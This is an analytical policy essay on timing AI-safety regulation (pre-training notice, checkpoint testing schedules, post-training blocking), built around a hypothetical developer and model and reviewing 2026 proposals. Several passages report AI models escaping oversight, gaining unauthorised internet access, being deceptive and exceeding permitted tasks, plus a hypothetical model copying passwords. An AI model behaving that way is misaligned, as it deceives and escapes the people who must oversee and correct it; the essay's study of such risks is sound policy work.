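Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the price of developing a frontier model, since companies already assess risks while planning and only a few can afford frontier runs. This is plausible for notice and plans. Approval is expensive mainly because the developer has to wait. At Heim and Koessler's price, Heron's compute costs about $8.4 million over 90 days, so a 60-day wait with reserved chips idle would waste about $5.6 million. Lost sales could easily exceed that, and patients and businesses would also get useful models later.

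A regulator can shorten the wait by accepting applications while developers are still designing their models, and by committing to a deadline. But a short deadline favours developers when the regulator is understaffed, as a new AI department probably would be. The 1938 American drug law gave officials only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after a drug had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

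Delay is also a greater disadvantage if competitors abroad don't have to wait. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such agreements, but the pause would start before it could reach any. Casar also says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address foreign competition. Foreign competition is hardly a concern for notice or basic security requirements, because neither slows a developer much.

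The objection about discretion is especially strong before training. Wilkins reports that the head of the new department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could keep moving the threshold. Larkfield might design Heron to stay below the threshold and then find that the threshold had changed. An official also has little evidence for judging an untrained model, so they could easily favour a political ally or refuse everyone for fear of blame, and a court would find it hard to tell that anything had gone wrong.

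A fixed threshold would soon be out of date, so the department seems to need some discretion to change it. Lawmakers could limit that discretion by requiring the department to exempt runs already under way and to give written reasons for each change, which a developer could challenge in court. They could also confine the decision before training to facts that an inspector can verify, such as whether the facility meets its security standard. A developer that met every condition would be entitled to approval. The department then couldn't stop a run merely because officials felt uneasy about it, and supporters of a ban may consider that power the main reason to require approval.

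Early duties can also entrench the companies that already lead. A $30 million facility is a minor expense for a company that spends billions, but it may put a start-up out of business. A pause could entrench the leaders further if it stops new training but leaves existing models on sale, because they would keep their customers while newcomers couldn't legally build a competing model above the threshold. The pause ends only when the department is fully staffed and has issued its rules, so a president or Congress that neglected the department could prolong it for years.

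High thresholds protect small developers, but only while dangerous capabilities need large training runs. The government could do more by helping to pay for secure data centres that small developers can rent instead of building their own. A pause could be set to expire unless lawmakers vote to extend it. A permanent approval system makes entrenchment harder to avoid, because established companies know the officials and have the staff to fill in the forms. Their advantage is smallest under duties that any competent developer can meet without asking for permission.

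## Requirements that apply during training

Once pretraining starts, Larkfield can test Heron itself instead of relying on forecasts. A lawmaker can therefore announce a rule before the run that makes the developer's obligations depend on test results. For example, the rule might require Larkfield to test a checkpoint every 15 days. If a checkpoint completes at least 80% of the steps in a standard cyberattack test, Larkfield would have to inform the regulator within three days and strengthen its security within 20.

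A conditional duty like this satisfies the notice premise even though a capability triggers it. Larkfield knows in advance which result triggers the duty and what it must then do, and it does not have to install the security until it gets that result.

Larkfield can comply even if the result is a complete surprise, because it can pause the run until the security is ready. At Heim and Koessler's price, Heron's chips cost about $93,000 a day, so 20 idle days would cost $1.9 million. Pausing is a much worse solution for the hardened facility, which takes nine months to build, because the idle chips would cost about $25 million, nearly as much as the facility. A precaution that takes this long to prepare still needs an earlier trigger, such as planned compute.

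### How often to test

A regulator could schedule tests by compute, by date or by measured progress. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, suggested testing at "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute". If Larkfield keeps the same methods throughout the run, effective compute doubles whenever ordinary compute does, so it can follow such a schedule without knowing how efficient its methods are.

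Spacing tests by doublings makes sense because each doubling of pretraining lowers a model's loss by roughly similar amounts. By DeepMind's formula, Heron's loss falls by about 0.024 as its training goes from 2.5 to 5 trillion tokens, and by about 0.020 as it goes from 5 to 10 trillion. But the gaps between tests become very long. If Larkfield tests Heron on day 11 and at every doubling after that, the later tests fall on days 22, 45 and 90, so nobody tests Heron between the middle of the run and the end of pretraining.

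Testing by date avoids the long gap between tests, though late in the run Larkfield would be testing models that have barely changed. It could also run a cheap automated test every day and a full test whenever the cheap score rises by a set amount. This saves money if the cheap test is sensitive to the skill that matters. The loss alone is not sensitive to that skill, for the same reasons that it is a poor guide to hacking.

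The draft code also listed events that could prompt a test, such as the end of a reinforcement learning phase or a decision to give the model internet access. These are useful because they mark changes in a model's capabilities, or in how much harm it could do, that a count of operations would not reflect.

### How much margin to leave

Safeguards should be ready before Heron becomes dangerous, so the score that triggers them (the alert line) must be lower than the capability threshold. Take the threshold to be the point at which a model completes the ten-step attack half the time, which requires a success rate of about 93% per step. In the worst case, Heron scores just below the alert line. It then keeps improving until the next test, while Larkfield waits for the result, and while Larkfield installs the safeguards. The alert line A therefore has to be

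A = L − g × (T + d + s) − e

L is the threshold and g is the fastest gain per day that Larkfield expects. T is the number of days between tests, d the number needed to get a result and s the number needed to install the safeguards. The last term, e, allows for tests that understate the model's ability.

If Larkfield's earlier models never gained more than 3 percentage points in 15 days, g is 0.2 points a day. Tests are 15 days apart, results take 5 days and the safeguards take 20, for a total of 40 days. Larkfield sets e at 5 points, including about 2 for chance, because a test of 1,000 separate steps is accurate to within about 2 points either way. The alert line is then 93 − 0.2 × 40 − 5, or 80%.

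If Larkfield agrees to pause training while it installs the safeguards, Heron can't improve during those 20 days and the threshold rises to 84%. Fewer harmless models would then trigger the duty, but each one that did would leave chips idle during the pause.

Here is how the schedule might go for Heron, with invented scores:

| Day | Training compute so far | Steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
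|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 68% | 2% |
| 30 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 71% | 3% |
| 45 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 74% | 5% |
| 60 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 76% | 6% |
| 75 | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 78% | 8% |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 79% | 9% |
| 105 | 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 95% | 60% |

Heron finishes pretraining one point below the alert line, so Larkfield doesn't have to do anything. Larkfield then spends 15 days on reinforcement learning with coding tasks, which adds only 3% to the compute, and the next test shows 95%. If Heron improved steadily over those days, it crossed the threshold on about day 103. Larkfield gets the result on day 110 and has the safeguards ready on day 130, so the parameters go without them for about 27 days even though Larkfield follows the rule throughout.

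The schedule failed because Larkfield based g, the assumed maximum daily gain, on pretraining. Heron gained more than a point a day during reinforcement learning, over five times that maximum. Large changes can happen late in development, as they did between the early and later versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

If g were 1.1 and Larkfield ran a shorter test every two days, got the results a day later and paused as soon as a score reached the alert line, that line would be 84%. Heron would reach it on the day 96 test, and Larkfield would stop the run on day 97, with Heron at about 87%. This works only because Larkfield now expects rapid improvement. If Heron gained all 16 points in one day, Larkfield would miss the crossing even on this schedule. It could go back to an earlier checkpoint and delete the later ones, but that wouldn't help if thieves had already copied them, so only precautions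 taken beforehand protect against a jump of that size.

### Testing an unfinished model

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may fail the attack test because it can't follow instructions or use the tools. To get a more realistic result, Larkfield can first give a copy of the checkpoint a short, standard round of post-training, as Singhal and colleagues did with base models. If this takes three days, d rises from 5 to 8, and the alert line must be slightly lower.

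A short round of post-training may still bring out much less capability than the full process will. Larkfield could estimate the difference from its earlier models. If post-training typically added 16 points to their scores, e should be at least 16, which lowers the alert line to 69%. Heron would have reached that line on day 30, and the safeguards would have been ready on day 55, well before the jump. However, many models that never become dangerous would also set off the alert. An average from earlier models is also only a guide, since *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a model's capabilities may not be known even immediately after development.

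Inference Magazine argues that good tests during training are becoming too expensive. Developers could once use multiple-choice questions to clear a model, because one that failed them was too weak to be dangerous. Now that models pass such tests, a high score shows little more than knowledge of what is on the internet. Testing what a person can do with a model's help is more informative. The magazine's example is a student who built a nuclear fusor, a small fusion device, in his kitchen in 36 hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It asks whether a developer would have to find a new student to test every checkpoint.

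That is a good objection to frequent human studies, which could easily take longer than the gap between tests. It is weaker against automated tests of agents, which Larkfield can run on a copy while training continues. The magazine also asks what a developer should conclude if 6 of 100 copies of an agent complete a task, or 60. A lawmaker can answer this by setting a threshold in advance, though with 100 attempts, a true success rate of 50% could easily produce anywhere from 40 to 60 successes.

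Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each of 13 tests, six during pretraining and seven during post-training, has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a score above the alert line, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49%. Requiring a second test before a long pause would be sensible, as long as the run stays stopped until the result arrives.

### Precursory capabilities

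Larkfield could save money by first testing for simpler skills that a dangerous capability depends on. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed this idea in two papers and summarised them in a 2025 post. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes these skills as "but for" skills, without which a model couldn't take the dangerous action. For instance, a model that can't operate a remote computer can't carry out an attack that requires it.

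Apollo Research would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities to ones just short of a "red line". Developers would report a skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, without waiting for release. The institutes would restrict the information more tightly for skills nearer the line, and would warn one another. Companies could also use the skills as tripwires in their own safety policies, which researchers have criticised as too vague and too hard for outsiders to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would seek initial agreement on the list of skills, which standards organisations could then formalise.

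A model must acquire the simpler skills that a complex capability requires before the capability itself, or at the same time. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help a developer work out which skills are necessary, since a model that lacks one may find another way to reach the same result. The simpler skills also may not appear early enough to serve as a warning. Heron might learn to operate remote computers and to complete the whole attack in the same two weeks of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's worked example, a series of skills leading to scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share), is an illustration and not a record of the order in which models acquired those skills.

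AISI's record of cyber skills offers some evidence that simpler skills appear before dangerous ones, because the best models managed beginners' tasks before they managed multi-stage attacks. But those were different models released over about two years, and a rule for training runs needs evidence from successive checkpoints of one model. A developer that saves as many checkpoints as the K2 Team did could collect this evidence by giving each checkpoint the same short post-training and recording when each skill appears. For Larkfield's original schedule to work, the simpler skill would have to appear at least 40 days before the dangerous one.

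Even a reliable precursor is more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. Imagine that 40 earlier models took both tests. None of the 10 that lacked the simpler skill could complete the attack, while six of the 30 that had it could. If Heron lacks the skill, Larkfield has good reason to think it isn't dangerous yet. If Heron has the skill, the chance that it is dangerous is about 20%, which is enough to justify the expensive tests but perhaps not to halt the run.

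### Who tests and who can stop the run

Larkfield's own engineers know Heron best and can test it fastest. They also have an incentive to test it gently, because a low score lets them avoid a pause. Outside testers lack that incentive unless Larkfield chooses and pays them, but they need access to an unreleased model. Sending them the parameters would create another opportunity for theft, so it is safer for them to work on Larkfield's computers.

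Government testers need to be skilled enough to challenge the developer's results. The Federal News Network opinion piece *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the United States has to rebuild its expertise. A government can also license private testers. *The Frontier Act*, a bill on the website of US Representative Lori Trahan, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations".

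Developers sometimes stop training voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of its internal models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. A stopping rule is more reliable if it specifies which result halts the run and doesn't depend on persuading the chief executive.

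A lawmaker could let an engineer or outside tester halt a training run for up to three days. A three-day halt would cost Larkfield about $280,000 in idle chips. Only the regulator could extend the halt, and it would have to give written reasons that Larkfield could challenge. A mistaken halt would then be fairly cheap, and nobody would have to prove within hours that Heron was dangerous.

### What to report, and when

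At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to tell trusted bodies, such as their home governments, what they couldn't safely publish. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists what companies should share under these promises before a training run begins, including the dates of the run, the planned compute, the data, the expected capabilities, the location of the chips, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. The list also includes the company's plan for monitoring the model during training, because even good forecasts can be wrong.

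A regulator can use some of these items to check others. Scaling laws relate compute and data to expected performance, so a regulator would question a report in which Larkfield listed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but forecast the abilities of a much smaller model. The regulator could also compare forecasts with results during the run. If Larkfield had forecast a score of 79% for day 90 and Heron reached it on day 45, Larkfield and the regulator would know that the forecast was too low in time to change the test schedule.

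Confidentiality is a greater concern than cost. Competitors could use the dates and compute to guess when a model will come out and what it cost, and attackers could use a detailed account of the model's security. Belfield therefore proposes publishing some facts and giving the full details only to governments and other trusted bodies. Test results from a run in progress need even more protection, because anyone who learned that Heron had just become good at hacking would know it was worth stealing.

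### Where a run begins and ends

These schedules depend on agreement about when Heron's training ends, but Larkfield may post-train the same base model every month for years and make separate versions for coding and legal work. If every update counts as a new run, Larkfield has to repeat the whole procedure even after correcting the model's tone, but if no updates count, it could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one without starting a new run.

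*The Frontier Act* would add the compute used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A developer therefore could not avoid a compute threshold by dividing up its work. But a running total is a poor basis for scheduling tests. If each round of post-training adds 3% of the original compute, Larkfield could complete 33 rounds before the total doubled.

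Ideally, Larkfield would begin a new test schedule whenever it starts a phase of training that could substantially increase Heron's skills, and end the schedule once it has tested the resulting parameters. Minor updates could get a quick automated check. A good result for the legal version shouldn't clear the coding version, and if Larkfield merges the two, it should run the tests again on the combined model.

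### Amodei's outline for legislation

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. In his follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law built on five principles. They would take effect at different moments:

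| Principle | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally |
| Testing and auditing | Once there is a model to test, with power to block further training as well as release |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuously, inside the company |
| Speed limit on AI improving AI | For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training |
| Pacing the frontier | When a model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

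According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would also have to disclose serious incidents. The risk assessment fits the notice premise well because Larkfield knows when it is about to start training or internal use.

Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would also stage simulated cyberattacks to see whether they could steal a model's parameters. Larkfield could face such an attack before training began, because the attack tests the building and not the model. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked developers to publish test results and hire at least one independent evaluator, which is a much weaker measure than the power to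 block training.

Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, as bank examiners do in some banks. They could see a warning on the day it appeared, which matters when a model can change as fast as Heron did in post-training. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

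The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable models. A developer couldn't use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models until the waiting period was over, and an agency could make the period much longer. The rule depends on a model's capabilities, but Larkfield would be able to measure them by the time the rule applied. It is less clear when the waiting period should begin if post-training never really ends. The rule would also have to cover checkpoints, or Larkfield could use an unfinished Heron to help build its successor before the waiting period began.

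The timing of the last principle is the least settled. Deutscher quotes Amodei as saying that governments should block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If a regulator acts on a checkpoint that has reached the threshold, the requirement applies during training and the developer can have fair notice of it. If the regulator blocks a run from starting because it expects the model to reach the threshold, the decision depends on a forecast, so the original argument applies. In his second post, *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Parekh thinks this principle and the power to block training together come close to "a license to train". He adds that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions.

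Amodei also considered limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research. He prefers thresholds because they reward developers for building safer technology, according to Johnson. Larkfield would find a compute limit easier to plan around but could do nothing to earn an exception.

### Responses to the outline

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, although no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if its progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory. This suggests that the readiness of a developer's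 own safeguards, which it can know before training, could be another trigger.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, the waiting periods would delay that by only 84 days. The legal minimum Amodei proposes would delay it by 360 to 540 days, but Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt it unless its competitors do. Six generations is a guess, and a waiting period delays progress only if the developer would otherwise have used the model immediately. If Larkfield would have spent the first two weeks testing Heron anyway, a 14-day rule would add no delay.

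Others object to recursive self-improvement itself, which the speed limit would still permit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on the practice. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement.

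Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law shouldn't stop states from passing stricter ones, and that following it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He mainly disputes the claim that careful developers can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without argument. If Mowshowitz is right, a rule that lets training continue once matching safeguards are in place has a serious gap, because some capabilities may have no matching safeguards.

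OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Like his, it would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. But according to Parekh, it included no role for government or means of enforcement. Under this plan, Larkfield would know before training which results should make it stop, but no outsider could force it to.

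## Requirements that apply after training

By day 110, Larkfield has tested its finished model and found that it can complete the whole ten-step attack about 60% of the time. Applying a rule for models with that capability no longer requires a guess. Larkfield can test the exact parameters it means to use or sell, and it can leave them idle until it knows which duties apply. Capability-based rules therefore fit best after training, even though a model can do harm before release.

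After training, Larkfield must decide whether its staff may use Heron, whether to release it, and whether to keep it on sale as people learn more about it. At each decision, Larkfield knows different things and can still prevent different harms.

### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold works in much the same way at each point. The developer tests the model, compares the result with the threshold, and then adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model.

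Whether a model counts as above or below a threshold can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is completing the attack at least half the time, and Heron succeeds in 57 of 100 attempts, which could be luck. If Larkfield has to show with 95% confidence that Heron is below the threshold, Heron can succeed at most 40 times. If the regulator has to show that Heron is above it, Heron must succeed at least 60 times. For any score in between, including 57, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Running 1,000 attempts narrows the disputed range to about 47% to 53%, so a lawmaker who doesn't want to argue about the burden of proof can require more testing.

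If Heron is over the threshold, Larkfield might train it to refuse such requests and add a filter that blocks them. Larkfield then has to test it again by paying skilled people to try to get round the safeguards. If they fail, Larkfield could sell access to the public. If they succeed, it could offer Heron only to customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or not release it. The filter is useless if Larkfield publishes the parameters, because users can remove it. A rule could therefore allow Larkfield to sell access to Heron but forbid it to offer the model for download.

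Lawmakers might also want to compare Heron with what attackers already have. If anyone can download a model that completes the attack 55% of the time, withholding Heron prevents little additional harm. But judging each model this way can let the risk grow gradually. If six developers in turn each release a model 5 points better than the last, attackers' success rate rises from 30% to 60%, though no single release looks important. A fixed threshold prevents this, but it sometimes holds back a model that would have changed nothing.

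### Before staff use the model

Larkfield's engineers will want to use Heron as soon as possible to write code, run experiments and perhaps design its successor. At this stage Larkfield has checkpoint scores and maybe a few days of tests on the final parameters, but it doesn't know how Heron behaves over weeks of real work with access to company systems.

Suppose Heron does something seriously unauthorised, such as copying passwords, about once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks has only a 5% chance of catching this. If 200 engineers then give Heron 50 tasks a day each, they should expect about one such incident a day. Larkfield would do better to start with ten engineers on an isolated network, where an incident can do little damage. At the same rate, they would give Heron 10,000 tasks in 20 days and have a 63% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A requirement before internal use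 therefore makes more sense as a limited trial than as a single test, with wider access if the logs look good.

The law also has to define internal use, because a ban on any use before testing would forbid the tests. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by exempting training, evaluation and legal compliance, and a similar exemption would work here. The testing requirement should probably apply from the first use for any other purpose, because engineers may start using a good checkpoint before training ends.

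In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", citing that summer's incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. Their request is reasonable, but a rule about internal use is much harder to enforce than one about release, because anybody can see that a product is on sale, while only the company's own logs record when its engineers began using a model. California already makes large developers report on the risks of internal use, but to check these reports, a regulator needs people inside the company or employees willing to come forward.

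### GPT-6.1 Astra

By the time it considers release, Larkfield can have results from outside testers, weeks of internal logs and trials of its safeguards. It can still prevent all misuse by customers, and if the model is downloadable, this is its last chance to do so.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI made a late decision to shelve the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

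OpenAI had presumably spent a great deal on the model by then, so the case is some evidence against the worry that developers will always release what they have paid for. But OpenAI soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A company whose next model is a year away would find it harder to shelve one. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it can loosen those requirements because it wrote them itself.

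The reported failures concern how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. A threshold based only on capabilities might not have covered it, since a model that shows no dangerous hacking ability in tests may still lie about its work. A law meant to catch such a model also needs a trigger based on behaviour. The argument about timing applies at least as strongly to this trigger, because a developer that can't forecast a model's skills is unlikely to forecast how often the model will exceed its instructions.

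A company that shelves a model's release can still use the model internally. If the model does not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, the company's own systems are among the first places it can cause problems.

### After release

Developers learn things from releasing a model that they can't learn in any other way. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes Dario Amodei's remark that a company has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. The article gives the example of ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days. Two researchers found that it responded to a request to repeat "TheNitromeFan" with the number 128. This oddity revealed no dangerous skill, so it proves less than the article suggests, but it does illustrate how users try things that no tester would think of.

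Users are more likely than testers to bring out a hidden behaviour because they have many more conversations with the model. If one conversation in 10,000 brings it out, a tester who tries 100 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, while a million users with one conversation each will bring it out about 100 times.

By then, Larkfield can only prevent further harm. If it runs Heron on its own servers, it can block the request, suspend the accounts involved or withdraw the model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but the order wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. A shutdown could also hurt customers who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses Heron to check prescriptions, so a regulator should usually try narrower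 measures first.

### What tests of a finished model miss

The main objection to waiting until after training is that developers don't fully know what their finished models can do either. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model can improve after training. It reviewed methods such as better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work through many steps, and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Where a method required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

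On those figures, Heron, which was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could come to perform like a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ or even 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates are rough, because a method that helps with mathematics may do nothing for hacking, and two methods used together may add little more than either alone. Developers have also built some of these methods into their products since 2023, so part of the gain now shows up in the first round of tests.

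More recent evidence suggests the same. AISI's results show that a low-effort test can miss a skill the model already has. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much post-training can improve a model, though that took a large effort by the developer rather than a clever prompt from a customer.

For a lawmaker, it matters whether later work revealed a capability or added it. If a better prompt gets Heron to complete the attack, Heron had the capability all along and Larkfield's test was inadequate. If another company spends $5 million training Heron on attack techniques, it has made a different model, and the new duties should mostly fall on that company. Giving Heron tools falls between these cases, because Larkfield should test with tools that customers can easily obtain but can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

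### Whether the same uncertainty counts against late rules

A critic could use this against the original argument. If ignorance of a model's capabilities makes capability-based duties unreasonable before training, it should also make them unreasonable after training.

That does not follow, because the notice premise requires only reasonable confidence, not certainty, and a developer can be far more confident about a model it has tested. Nobody can be certain that a model lacks a capability, as the Centre for Future Generations explains. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, it can lie, but if it lies in none of them, the tests have ruled out lying only in those hundred situations.

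How much more Larkfield learns from testing the finished model than from its forecast depends on how reliably the test detects the capability. The earlier forecast gave Heron a 29% chance of completing the attack at least half the time. If a test detects this capability in 80% of the models that have it and never reports it by mistake, a positive result confirms that Heron has it, while a negative result lowers the chance from 29% to about 8%. But if the test detects the capability in only 30% of the models that have it, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 22%, so Larkfield learns little beyond what it knew from the forecast.

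After training, a single good test can show that Heron has the capability, which no forecast can do. A duty triggered by a positive result is therefore well justified, even if testing misses a great deal. An exemption based on a negative result is much harder to justify. A fine for a capability that a hobbyist discovers a year after release, using a previously unknown method, would be as unfair as the imaginary statute that put Larkfield in breach before it had a model to test.

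A lawmaker can avoid that unfairness by specifying how thoroughly Larkfield must search, including which tools, how much computation and how much fine-tuning to use. A negative result could then remain valid for six months, or until Larkfield trains Heron further or a much better method becomes public. If somebody demonstrates the capability in the meantime, Larkfield would have a fixed number of days to respond.

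This works for a model on Larkfield's servers, where the margin for error only has to cover improvements made before the next test. If Larkfield publishes the parameters, no later test can help, so the margin has to cover every improvement anyone might make. That is a good reason to set a lower threshold for publishing a model than for selling access to it.

The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governments shouldn't rely on capability tests alone, and notes that the UK's institute won't label any system "safe". Both points seem right, but they are reasons to add other protections, such as liability, rather than to apply capability-based rules earlier, when there is even less evidence.

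### What it would take to block a model

Several American proposals from late 2026 would let the government act on a finished model. They differ in how much it must show first.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

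The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The court's power covers use as well as release, so it appears to extend to internal use.

The word "imminent" makes this test hard to meet. Heron's 60% success rate wouldn't be enough, because the department would also have to show that someone was likely to use Heron for a very large attack soon. That is hard to show about a model that nobody outside Larkfield has used. The draft is therefore better suited to an emergency after release than to a decision before it, unless a judge reads "imminent" to mean "imminent if the company releases the model".

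In June, Anthropic had proposed a broader framework that would give governments the power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. In it, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

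In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Calvin thinks the bill would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

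Involving a judge has some merit. In June, US export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for more than two weeks, and a company in that position has reason to fear officials who can act alone. But Anthropic's draft bill could involve an independent judge without so high a threshold or so one-sided a list of harms. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as saying that the draft leaves out some things the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

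Senate negotiators considered the opposite procedure, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. The reported terms apply to the most advanced models and explicitly cover only their release, not internal use. They also include a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. The duty could apply indirectly to internal use if unsafe use inside the company counted as a breach.

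Who has to go to court matters most while the facts are in dispute. Suppose a case takes 30 days, and keeping Heron off the market for that month would cost Larkfield $8 million. If releasing Heron carries a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm in that month, the expected harm is $50 million, so Heron should stay off the market until the judge decides. At 0.1%, the expected harm is $5 million, so Larkfield should be free to sell it in the meantime. The Senate approach is better for the first case and Anthropic's for the second, which suggests that the default should depend on the test results.

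The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, has a simpler trigger. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks or help build chemical and biological weapons, and it would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Larkfield knows when it is about to use or release Heron, so it would know when it has to test. But the ban could apply before Larkfield knows that Heron is covered, unless the ban begins only after a test has shown what the system can do.

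| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Apparently covered |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A finding that a model is unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not in the reported blocking power |
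| AI Threat Prevention Act | Plans to use or deploy a dangerous type of system | Independent testers assess it; the summary names no final decision-maker | Apparently covered |

Newer bills in Congress go further than Anthropic's draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model's release, and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, during which several generations of models could arrive.

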